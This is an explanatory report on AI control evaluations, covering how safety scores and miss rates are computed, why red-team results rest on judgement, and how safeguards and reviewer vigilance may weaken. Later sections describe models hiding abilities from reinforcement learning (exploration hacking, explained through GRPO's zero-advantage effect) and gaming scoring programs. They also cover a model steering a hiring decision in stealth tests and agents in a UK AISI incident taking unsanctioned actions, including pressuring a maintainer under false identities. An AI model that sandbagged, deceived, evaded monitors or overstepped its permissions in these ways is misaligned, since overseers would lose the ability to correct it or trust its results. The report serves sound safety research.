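A control evaluation usually produces two scores, one for usefulness and one for safety. Usefulness is how well the model does its ordinary tasks when it works honestly under the safeguards. To score safety, evaluators run each of the red team's working attack policies many times and measure its miss rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the proxy outcome before anything stops them. Safety is one minus the miss rate of the strongest policy tested, so a 12% miss rate gives a safety score of 88%.

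### Why the scores come from separate runs

The developer doesn't know whether the model is honest or scheming, so it has to consider how the safeguards would perform in either case. If the model is honest, the safeguards have nothing to catch and only make it less useful, by blocking harmless actions or delaying work for review. Evaluators measure this loss of usefulness by letting the model work honestly. If the model is scheming, the developer mainly wants to know whether an attack would get past the safeguards, which a run without attacks can't show.

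Evaluators also need the honest runs to decide how high a suspicion rating must be for a run to be flagged. In *Simulated Control Evaluations*, Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (2026) had monitors rate each run's suspiciousness from 0 to 10. In their main comparison, they set each monitor's cut-off so that it would flag 5% of the honest runs, a share they call the audit budget. An attack counted as detected only if its rating passed the cut-off.

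Neither score means much without the other, because a company can get perfect safety by switching the model off, which leaves no usefulness, or keep all the usefulness by running it with no safeguards, which may leave very little safety. The textbook chapter *Control Evaluations* describes the achievable compromises as a frontier and notes that extra safety can become very expensive. For example, raising the share of actions that people review from 0.1% to 1% may add little safety at considerable cost. The simplest way to compare two sets of safeguards is to hold usefulness or the audit budget fixed and see which is safer.

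### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a company has 500 test tasks. When its model works honestly, it solves 400 tasks without safeguards and 380 with safeguards. Usefulness is therefore 76%, or 95% of the baseline without safeguards.

The safeguards may not have caused all of the 20-task drop, because a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If the model lost 22 tasks and gained 2, the safeguards almost certainly caused most of the drop, but if it lost 100 and gained 80, the drop could easily be chance. The company should also check how many tasks its trusted model can solve alone. If it solves 370, the untrusted model adds only ten under these safeguards, which may not be worth the risk.

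The red team then tests three attack policies, with 200 attempts each.

| Attack policy | Attempts | Misses | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| B | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| C | 200 | 6 | 3% |

Policy B is the strongest, so safety is 88%. Averaging the three policies would give a miss rate of 6.7% and a safety score of about 93%, but a scheming model with access to policy B would have no reason to split its attempts among all three.

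The 12% is probably a little too high. The company picked policy B because it had the most misses, and a policy can have the most misses partly by luck. Suppose all three policies really had a miss rate of 10%. Each would average 20 misses in 200 attempts, but the highest count of the three would average about 24. With twenty such policies, the highest would average about 28, or 14%. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the general rule that choosing which result to report changes its statistical properties, even when each analysis is valid on its own.

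The usual remedy is to test the chosen policy again on new attempts. The company runs policy B on 200 of them, having decided beforehand to report the result whatever it is. The safeguards miss 20, so the miss rate is 10% and safety is 90%. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 7% to 15%. If another policy had come close to B in the first run, the company would have to rerun that one too, because B might have come first by luck.

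Choosing a safeguard with the same data used to score it creates the opposite bias, which is more dangerous. If the blue team tests ten versions of a monitor on 200 attack attempts, and every version has a true miss rate of 10%, the best will show a miss rate of about 7% on average. The company would then deploy a monitor that misses more attacks than its score indicates. A fresh run corrects this too.

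The interval of 7% to 15% also assumes that the 200 attempts are independent. They might instead come from 20 kinds of task with ten attempts on each, and a monitor that misses one attempt of a given kind is likelier to miss the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 10 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and 200 attempts carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 6% to 17%. Kaur describes this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly where it is large.

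A larger error can arise when the company applies the score to an environment it didn't test. When Olmo and colleagues used results from one test setting to predict safety in another, the typical error was 10.1 percentage points. They reduced it to 3.6 points by having a language model simulate the second setting. They also found that safety varied with the kind of harm attempted, with a standard deviation of 20.2 points across categories. An overall score of 90% could therefore include kinds of harm for which safety is nearer 70%. A scheming model could attempt only those harms, so a policy that does this needs its own score.

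### Failed attacks that nobody notices

Scoring safety as one minus the miss rate credits the safeguards for every attack that fails, even when it fails because of the model's own mistakes. In Olmo and colleagues' experiments, only 25.5% of the attacks succeeded. With no monitoring, the miss rate would have been 25.5% and the safety score would have been nearly 75%.

Olmo and colleagues use a different score that avoids the problem:

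safety = P(detected) / [P(detected) + P(undetected and successful)]

The safety score leaves out attacks that fail unnoticed. A detected attack counts in the safeguards' favour even if it would have failed anyway, because the developer still learns that the model attacked. With no monitoring, the score is zero.

The formula gives the chance that the developer catches the model before it succeeds, if the model can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a chance d of detection and a chance s of undetected success. Otherwise nothing happens and the model tries again. Adding up the chances that detection comes on the first attempt, the second, and so on gives

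d + (1 − d − s)d + (1 − d − s)²d + … = d / (d + s)

The two scores can differ widely when applied to the company's fresh run of policy B. In each row of the table, the safeguards miss 20 of the 200 attempts.

| Detected | Failed unnoticed | One minus the miss rate | Chance of detection before a success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 120 | 60 | 90% | 86% |
| 20 | 160 | 90% | 50% |

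One minus the miss rate is the right score if the model gets only one attempt. If a failed attempt leaves no trace and the model can try again, the alternative score is much more informative, but an evaluation that records only misses can't produce it.

### From a miss rate to the risk of a deployment

A 10% miss rate means that each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding. The risk over a whole deployment also depends on how many successes the harm requires, how many attempts the model gets, and what the developer does after detecting an attempt.

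In a favourable case, causing the harm takes three undetected successes, and a single detection ends the deployment. If attempts are independent and the developer detects every attack that doesn't succeed, the model has to succeed three times in a row. With a 10% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

In an unfavourable case, one success is enough to cause the harm, the model makes 20 attempts, and detection doesn't stop any of them, perhaps because reviewers read the logs weeks later. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

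| Successes needed | Effect of a detection | Risk at a 10% miss rate | Risk at 7% to 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | Ends the deployment | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| One | Ends the deployment | 10% | 7% to 15% |
| One in 20 attempts | None | 88% | 77% to 96% |

The assumptions about the deployment matter far more here than the statistical uncertainty in the miss rate. *Control Evaluations* suggests that a developer could set a limit for the whole deployment, such as a chance of less than 0.1% that the model steals data. A miss rate just under 10% would meet that limit in the favourable case, but it would have to be about 1 in 20,000 in the unfavourable case.

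The favourable case gets much worse if attacks can fail unnoticed, because the model can then try again. The chance of three successes before the first detection is (s / (d + s))³, where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds undetected and d is the chance that it is detected. If the developer detects 120 of 200 attempts and 20 succeed undetected, the risk is about 0.3%. If it detects only 20 and 20 succeed undetected, the risk is 12.5%, although the miss rate is 10% in both cases.

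Independence is also a strong assumption. In an extreme alternative, the safeguards have a 10% chance of containing a blind spot that lets through every attempt by policy B, and otherwise they catch every attempt. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the risk is 10% in both cases, which is 100 times the earlier figure for the favourable case and about a ninth of the figure for the unfavourable one. Real deployments probably fall between independence and this extreme, since attempts that follow the same policy against the same monitor are likely to succeed or fail together.

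The company therefore needs a model of its deployment as well as a control evaluation, and there is no standard way to build such a model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges a similar difficulty in testing for misuse, where red teams can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but relating that to overall risk needs more research. All the risks here are also calculated on the assumption that the model is scheming, so they are upper bounds on the total risk.

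### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

The 10% miss rate applies to policy B, but the company wants to know the miss rate for whatever attack its model would choose, which could be higher or lower.

It could be higher because the red team may have overlooked a better policy. If an untested policy would get through 30% of the time, safety against a model that found it is only 70%, and more runs of policy B wouldn't reveal this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low. It notes that testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources, and that the team's makeup and instructions can change the result considerably.

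The safety score depends on the strongest policy tested, so a more thorough search tends to lower it. A company whose red team stops after three policies will probably report higher safety than one that tests thirty, even if their safeguards are identical. Scores from different companies are therefore hard to compare unless the red teams had similar skill, time and allowances.

The company's model could also have a miss rate below 10%, because it may be unable to carry out policy B, for example if fine-tuning taught the stand-in a skill the model lacks. If the model could carry out only policy A, the relevant miss rate would be about 5%. Soto (2025), in *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, thinks evaluators should probably forbid training the stand-in in a skill that careful tests have shown the model lacks.

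The talk *AI Control Needs Redteaming* describes using the red team's success rate on representative tasks to estimate an upper bound on the chance of harm. This bound holds only if the red team's advantages outweigh whatever it overlooked, which Balesni and colleagues could only assume. There is no reason to expect the overestimate from those advantages to cancel the underestimate from the oversights. More attempts with policy B would narrow the interval around 10% without correcting either error.

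The company can find out how much the result depends on a disputed allowance by running policy B again without it. If the miss rate falls from 10% to 4%, the allowance accounts for more than half of the measured risk, and the company can focus on whether a real model would have that advantage. Finding a missing policy is harder because the company doesn't know what to look for.

### What zero misses would show

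Suppose that the fresh run of policy B had produced no misses in 200 attempts. The safety score would be 100%, but the true miss rate could still be above zero. If it were 1.5%, the safeguards would stop all 200 attempts about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A higher miss rate would make a clean run even less likely, so the company could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 1.5%. For n independent attempts, the exact bound is

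1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

A miss rate of 1.5% could still be dangerous. In the unfavourable deployment above, with 20 attempts and no response to detection, it gives a 26% chance of harm. To lower the bound to the 1 in 20,000 needed for a 0.1% risk, the company would have to run about 60,000 independent attempts without a miss. It could afford that only if the attempts were cheap and automatic. Many companies would find it easier to lower the risk by responding faster to detections.

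The bound also applies only to policy B. The 200 attempts are a large sample of its performance, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a better policy exists. For that question, each trial is a whole campaign in which a red team searches for a policy. Kaur stresses that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial. An independent trial has to start from the beginning, with a different person or random starting point and no shared information.

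### How much a failed campaign is worth

Kaur's formula for a run of failures, used earlier to show why an attack must work with the safeguards off, also applies to whole campaigns. Let q₁ now be the chance that a campaign gets through if the safeguards have a serious weakness, and q₀ the chance if they are acceptable. If n independent campaigns all fail, the odds of a serious weakness are multiplied by the same factor as before, ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

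Kaur also expresses the evidence in bits, where one bit in favour of safety halves the odds of a weakness. The number of bits is n × |log₂((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))|.

| q₁ | q₀ | Failed campaigns | Odds multiplied by | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.17 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 0.13 | 2.92 bits |

The red team is equally good at exploiting a serious weakness in both cases. But when q₀ is 0.85, it nearly always defeats acceptable safeguards too, so its campaigns rarely fail whether or not there is a weakness. Five failures by this red team therefore provide less evidence than one failure by a red team that rarely defeats acceptable safeguards.

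A red team with very generous allowances could easily end up in this position. The company would also learn little from its successes. A successful campaign multiplies the odds of a serious weakness by only 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, when q₀ is 0.85, compared with nine when q₀ is 0.1. Allowances make a test more cautious, but they can make it worse at distinguishing good safeguards from bad ones.

The number of campaigns a company needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe deployment would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the deployment is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator should approve the deployment only if the evidence cuts the odds of danger by a factor of at least 100. Three failed campaigns are enough if q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, but twelve are needed if q₀ is 0.85 instead.

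Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, so it deserves some caution. The formula is elementary probability, as Kaur says, and readers can check it themselves. The probabilities in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves and are not estimates for real red teams.

### Measuring whether the red team would find a weakness

The company can't use the formula without some estimate of q₁. If a red team finds nothing, the safeguards may be strong or the team may be bad at finding weaknesses, and the company would see the same result in either case.

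A positive control helps to separate these explanations. In laboratory science, the term means a sample known to contain what the test should detect. If the test comes back negative on that sample, something is wrong with the test. Kaur's version is a model known to have the dangerous ability, which testers use to measure how often their procedure brings it out. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them, and argues that without this rate nobody can tell how much a null result means. In a control evaluation, the company can plant a known weakness in a copy of its safeguards and see whether a red team that doesn't know about it finds it.

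One planted weakness isn't enough to estimate q₁ precisely. If ten independent campaigns each face a planted weakness and nine find it, the best estimate of q₁ is 0.9, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to nearly 1. With q₀ at 0.1, one failed campaign against the real safeguards provides 3.17 bits of evidence if q₁ is 0.9 and only about 1 bit if it is 0.55. A cautious company would use the lower figure until it had run more of these trials.

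Kaur thinks q₀ is harder to estimate, because the company would need safeguards it already knew were acceptable. If the company has only an upper bound on q₀, it can put that bound in the formula to get a minimum for the strength of the evidence. For example, if q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is at most 0.5, one failed campaign provides at least 2.3 bits of evidence.

The planted weaknesses also have to resemble the ones the company is worried about. People can only plant weaknesses that somebody has thought of, and these may be easier to find than a real one that everyone has overlooked. If so, the measured q₁ would be too high, and the company would treat the red team's failure to find a weakness as stronger evidence than it is.

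## The view that the result rests on judgement

Some supporters of control evaluations doubt that the results can give a reliable upper limit on risk. Joshua Clymer came to this view while working with Shlegeris and UK AISI on a sketch of a control safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular setting. In *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, published by Redwood Research in January 2025, Clymer writes that he used to picture a control evaluation as a "magical box" that would take a developer's red team, safeguards and computing power and produce a reliable bound on risk. By the time he published the commentary, he no longer put much faith in any mechanical process.

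Clymer changed his mind because of the number of choices involved. Someone has to decide which harms to test, whether the proxy outcomes resemble real harms, and how far the red team may modify the model, and then turn the red team's success rate into an estimate of risk. Clymer doesn't think developers could practically settle all of this with decisive experiments, so he expects every safety case to depend partly on judgement, though he still thinks the work is worth doing.

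### Harms that nobody listed

Balesni and colleagues make it an explicit assumption of any control argument that the people who list the threats have found every unacceptable outcome. They give seven threat scenarios, from corrupting a later model's training data to sabotaging military systems, and say that the list is not exhaustive. They suggest devoting substantial resources to the search and involving a wide range of experts, but they know of no agreed procedure for making sure that nothing is missing.

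A threat the company overlooked can add more risk than all the threats it measured. Suppose it estimates from its tests that the chance of harm from a scheming model is 2%. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that it overlooked some route to harm, and that its safeguards would fail 50% of the time against that route. Its overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, more than three times the measured figure. Thousands of extra test runs would make the 2% more precise, but the 10% and 50% would still be matters of judgement. Greenblatt and Shlegeris made this kind of adjustment when they guessed that a measured risk below 1% might really be 5% to 20%.

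### Proxies that may not resemble the harm

Some harms are much easier to imitate than others. Stealing dummy data takes much the same steps as stealing real data, so a test of data theft can be fairly realistic. But Balesni and colleagues' scenarios also include a model that significantly delays safety research, and one that persuades its developer's leaders to relax safety testing. An evaluator could test whether a researcher accepts one misleading summary of an experiment, but would still have to judge how many such summaries would cause a significant delay, or whether colleagues would notice when later experiments failed.

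Balesni and colleagues think that tasks involving people, large systems or long periods are especially hard to represent in tests. Some abilities might show up only once a model deals with millions of people and other AI systems. Larger and more varied sets of tasks and criticism from outside experts would help, but Balesni and colleagues expect the gap between tests and real deployments to grow as models take on more complex work.

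### Attacks that outlast the test

Clymer worries that test tasks might be useless because models will carry out strategies over periods too long to simulate. A test might last a few days, while a deployment runs for months. A model could do a little damage each week, with no single step serious enough to count as the proxy outcome. The evaluators would record no miss when the test ended, even if the attack was going to plan.

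They can't easily extrapolate from a short test either. Suppose an attack takes 50 small steps and the safeguards detect 2% of such steps in the test. If each step has an independent 2% chance of detection, the whole attack escapes notice about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If the safeguards instead have a 2% chance of recognising every step of this kind, and otherwise recognise none, the attack escapes 98% of the time. The short test would show the same detection rate in both cases. A reviewer who looked at all 50 steps together might also spot a pattern that no single step reveals, and then even 36% would be too high.

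Long attacks also limit how often the red team can retry, and the ability to retry is one of the main reasons for calling its results cautious. If an attack takes three months, the red team can try it only four times a year, unless the company builds several copies of the test environment. Evaluators could split the attack into stages and test each one separately. Balesni and colleagues mention a similar technique for estimating a model's chance of completing a task that is too hard for it. But someone still has to judge whether success at each stage means the whole attack would succeed, since the model might lose track of its plan or a colleague might rewrite the code the attack depends on.

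Clymer proposes limiting how long an attack can last. He argues that control is feasible largely because untrusted models are "time-bound", and he is convinced that developers should restrict communication between AI systems and divide up their work. Regular resets, for example, could keep an attack short enough for evaluators to simulate. The company would then have to show that no plan survives a reset, which it can test.

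### Choices about the stand-in and the final figure

Clymer's question of how far the red team may modify the untrusted model is also hard to settle, because no one can tell from the score alone whether the stand-in was trained too little or too much. The company can test a lightly trained version and a heavily trained one and report the range, but if the range is wide, someone has to judge which end is closer to the truth.

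Turning the score into a risk estimate leaves even more room for disagreement, since the same 10% miss rate can mean a 0.1% or an 88% chance of harm under different assumptions about the deployment. A company that settled on one figure would still have to decide whether the risk was acceptable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companies' published safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, whereas risk management in aviation and nuclear power does. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

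### Safeguards that weaken after the test

A control evaluation measures the safeguards as they are during the test. Balesni and colleagues add the assumption that the safeguards will work equally well throughout deployment, but they give several reasons to doubt it. Reviewers become less vigilant when the work is routine and nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Changes to the company's systems can introduce new weaknesses, and researchers may discover new attacks. The model might also learn how its safeguards work and adapt to them. Anyone who steals the model can run it without safeguards.

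A drop in vigilance could let many more attacks through. Suppose that a monitor sends 80% of attacks to a human reviewer, who recognises 90% of those during the test. The safeguards then catch 72% of attacks and miss 28%. If the reviewer recognises only 60% six months later, the safeguards catch 48% and miss 52%, with no change to the software. The reviewer may also have done better in the test than in ordinary work, because attacks came often and the reviewer may have known to expect them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions other limits on human oversight, such as how fast people can make decisions and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

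Balesni and colleagues recommend regular simulated attacks, which keep reviewers alert and show whether their performance is slipping. They also recommend several layers of safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster, and measures to stop copies of the model from sharing what they learn about the safeguards. Even then, they advise scepticism about how well safeguards will work over time against a highly capable adversary.

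### Whether another red team would get the same result

If a second red team tested the same safeguards, it might report a very different miss rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, that questions whether red teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results. According to the report, the outcome can change significantly with the team's makeup and instructions, the number of rounds of attacks, and the model's access to tools. Some exercises in the survey had a single round, while others had repeated rounds, with each informing the next. Subject experts and people from universities and AI firms examined different risks than other testers did, and in more detail. The survey also found no standards for what a team should disclose about its work.

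In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that two exercises testing the same system for the same kind of harm might have almost nothing in common in their instructions. They then had an AI model run 22,500 simulated attacks on five target models, including itself, using 45 versions of the instructions. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, while changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. These factors would raise a 10% success rate to about 12.1% and 12.7%. Both effects are modest, but the choice of harm mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions that produced it.

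All of this research concerns ordinary red teaming, and Feffer and colleagues' simulations had no human participants, so the size of the effect may be quite different for experts who spend weeks on a control evaluation. Control evaluations also have the advantage that an attack policy can be saved. A second team that ran the same policy against the same safeguards should get roughly the same miss rate, although the search that produced the policy may not be reproducible.

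### What more testing could settle

More testing helps when evaluators can identify what they are unsure about and vary it. For example, a company could give three independent red teams the same instructions and compare their strongest attacks. If the miss rates were 8%, 10% and 12%, the company could be fairly confident that the result didn't depend much on which team it hired. If the rates were 2%, 10% and 45%, a company that had hired only the first team would have badly underestimated the risk. Repeated drills can measure how fast reviewers lose vigilance, and longer simulations can cover some slower attacks.

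Testing cannot show that a list of threats is complete. A new red team might find a missing threat, but a team that finds nothing may share the first team's blind spots. If a decision is due next month, a company cannot first observe an attack that would take two years to unfold. Experiments also cannot determine how much risk the company should accept.

These gaps matter less when a model is far too weak to defeat its safeguards, because even a poor estimate leaves a wide safety margin. Clymer thinks control seemed so robust mainly because the models of early 2025 were "toddler programmers". Once models match the best human programmers and work much faster, he expects people to be very unsure how well their safeguards would hold. Models have improved a lot since he wrote that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more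 time to meet its safety standards.

### Why write the argument down anyway

The main reply to these doubts is that a written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, even if it can't prove that a system is safe. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's written case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It also suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. Anthropic could act on each of these criticisms, which would have been difficult if it had published only its conclusion.

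METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This supports Clymer's point about judgement, because the reviewers had to decide how much weight to give evidence from outside the tests. A few weeks without an incident would be weak evidence about a scheming model's intentions, but the absence of dramatic new abilities in that time is more useful, because it suggests that the earlier tests hadn't badly underestimated what the model could do.

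Outside reviewers can also find gaps in coverage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) pointed out that another Anthropic risk argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. A team can learn just as much by writing a safety case for a real system. The talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes a team that had spent more than two years on such arguments, including detailed exercises about hypothetical future models. When the team wrote a case for a real deployment, with a separate argument for each of nine routes to harm, it ran into important constraints from working with current models and actual security systems.

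Clymer gives similar reasons for continuing. He considers safety cases the best way he has found to make consistent progress on how to evaluate safety. He learned from working through the details that many of his earlier views about control were naive. He also thinks that understanding the weaknesses more clearly helps developers decide which to fix first, and could help researchers recognise when a situation is bad enough to raise the alarm publicly.

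Clymer admitted that the work is slow and could become a waste of time, like "polishing brass on the Titanic", and that many of the failures he considered seemed far-fetched. He also doubted that governments would make safety cases an effective form of regulation. Still, he recommended that each leading AI company and relevant government body have at least one person who works through the details or collaborates closely with someone who does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September 2026, while acknowledging how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI listed them among the processes it had introduced.

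## The view that the attacker should be a model

A red team can test only the attacks its members think of, so some researchers want to rely less on human imagination. They could train a model to discover attacks by trial and error, or study what models can do and what they have already done unprompted.

### Training a model to find attacks

AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, part of its Alignment Project research agenda, points out that current control evaluations rely on researchers to identify and test the most effective attack policy. It suggests training attack policies by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In a control evaluation, the model would try to reach the proxy outcome and would score well if it succeeded without being stopped.

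A red team might have time to develop a few dozen strategies, while a training run can make many thousands of attempts and build on small improvements that no person would have noticed. The resulting policy also suits the model that has to carry it out, which human plans don't always do, as the sabotage tests in SHADE-Arena showed. When the blue team changes a safeguard, the evaluators can run the training again.

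People would still choose the harm, build the setting and write the scoring rule. Training searches for better ways to reach a given proxy outcome, so it won't reveal a kind of harm that nobody listed. Training can also fail. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) reports that its first training runs either failed to improve the policy or made it worse.

Long training also makes the stand-in more likely to gain a skill the deployed model lacks. AISI calls this overelicitation and wants research on how to get a model's best performance without teaching it new skills.

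### A model that resists its training

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. A model that wanted to hide an ability could avoid ever using it during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, explain the problem for GRPO, a common training method that has the model attempt each task several times and compares the results. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

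Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the attempt's score, and R̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, so the method treats every advantage as zero and the model learns nothing from the scores.

Suppose the model attempts each task 16 times, and an honest effort would succeed 5% of the time. About 56% of these groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success to learn from (1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56). If the model instead deliberately succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, a run with 1,000 groups has about an 85% chance of containing no success at all. The evaluators would see the same lack of progress if the attack were beyond the model's abilities, so they might conclude that the safeguards were strong.

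To test whether a model could keep this up, Jang and colleagues trained some models to underperform deliberately on biosecurity or AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the hidden abilities. The models resisted this training and still did well on related tasks. Reinforcement learning had largely recovered hidden abilities in earlier work by other researchers, but those models imitated a weaker model rather than following a strategy of their own.

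Because the researchers built in the resistance, these experiments show that it is possible but not that it is common. Jang and colleagues also found that the leading models could reason explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training. They think such models are currently limited by whether they act on this reasoning, rather than by whether they can produce it.

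Partial resistance may be harder to notice. A model could let its score rise for a while and then settle on a mediocre attack. The training would appear to have worked, and the company would report a miss rate measured against a policy that the model had deliberately kept weak.

In the experiments, monitoring the models' reasoning or actions could reveal the resistance, and so could making small random changes to their internal numerical values. Training the models on examples of good performance quickly restored the hidden abilities. Evaluators could likewise train an attacker model on examples of successful attacks, but if people write those examples, the evaluation again depends on human imagination, at least as a starting point.

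### A policy that exploits the scoring

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the scoring program counts as success. In the imagined company, the program might check whether an entry in the test dataset differs from the original. A trained policy could learn to change entries in ways that trigger this check but would never affect a model trained on the data. The evaluation would then record a miss even though the safeguards had let through only a harmless edit.

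A model attacker that fools the scoring program into recording harmless attacks as misses makes the safeguards look worse than they are, whereas one that resists attacking makes them look better. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents tried to fool a scoring program during a test at OpenAI. Evaluators can correct the miss rate by having people inspect some of the recorded misses. If the measured rate is 30% and only 30 of 50 inspected misses would have caused real damage, the corrected rate is about 18%. Inspection is much harder when the harm is subtle, such as a slight bias in a safety experiment, because people may not agree on which cases count.

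### Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness

A developer could also measure the model's own abilities directly. Google DeepMind did this in 2025 for stealth, the ability to get around oversight while appearing to do the assigned work, and situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about oneself and one's surroundings. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled person to do severe harm by scheming. If a model clearly lacks either, the developer can argue without a red team that it couldn't do such harm.

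In the stealth tests, the model had an official task and a secret harmful one, and it worked under some form of oversight. For example, it helped a person choose between job applicants while secretly trying to get the weaker one hired. In the situational awareness tests, the model had to discover an unmentioned restriction on itself to finish its task. The testers told the models to pursue the goal even if this meant being stealthy or breaking rules, so the results measure the models' ability to do these things, not their inclination.

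| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tests | 5 | 11 |
| To pass a test, a model had to | Beat the better half of the human testers | Succeed in more than 20% of attempts |
| Passes needed to reach the danger threshold | 4 | 9 |
| Most tests passed by one model | 2 | 3 |

The argument for safety would fail only if a model reached both thresholds, and none of the seven models came close. Phuong and colleagues admit that the exact thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. They had planned to compare models with the top 5% of people, but used the top half because the human samples were small, as few as five people on some tests. They also took no measures against sandbagging, so a model that hid its abilities would have appeared safe.

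In the hiring test, participants with no assistant or an honest one almost always chose the better applicant. Gemini 2.5 Pro got participants to choose the weaker one without arousing suspicion in 43% of trials, compared with 32% for human saboteurs. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers thought speed explained most of it, because participants relied less on a person who took longer to reply. When they delayed the model's replies, its success rate fell by eight percentage points. A human red team could therefore have underestimated this attack because it replied more slowly, even if its arguments were as good as the model's.

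*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found the situational awareness tests too narrow to support a general conclusion, because most of them concerned configuration settings and each took place within a single session. They would therefore miss awareness that a model builds up over several sessions. The review added that a model without much situational awareness could still do harm if its working environment provided the necessary information or access, for example through leaked passwords.

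The results also describe models from the first half of 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in experiments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now lists stealth and situational awareness as a capability level that the company tracks. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company reported gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its tests of machine-learning research and misalignment but gave no details. Phuong and colleagues made their tests fairly easy so that failure would be strong evidence of safety. The tests will become less useful as models start to pass them, because passing doesn't show how much harm a model could do.

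Other researchers have measured models' inclination to misbehave. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when a red-teaming auditor ran the simulation. The models sometimes recognised that they were in a test, which usually made them behave more safely but occasionally less safely, so rates from simulations may not carry over to real work.

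### Unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's tests

Incidents are somewhat less artificial than these tests. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during an evaluation of hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run one challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it. That person refused, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

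Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but the conditions encouraged extreme behaviour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. In others, agents went beyond the rules even though they had the instructions they needed. AISI was not certain when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

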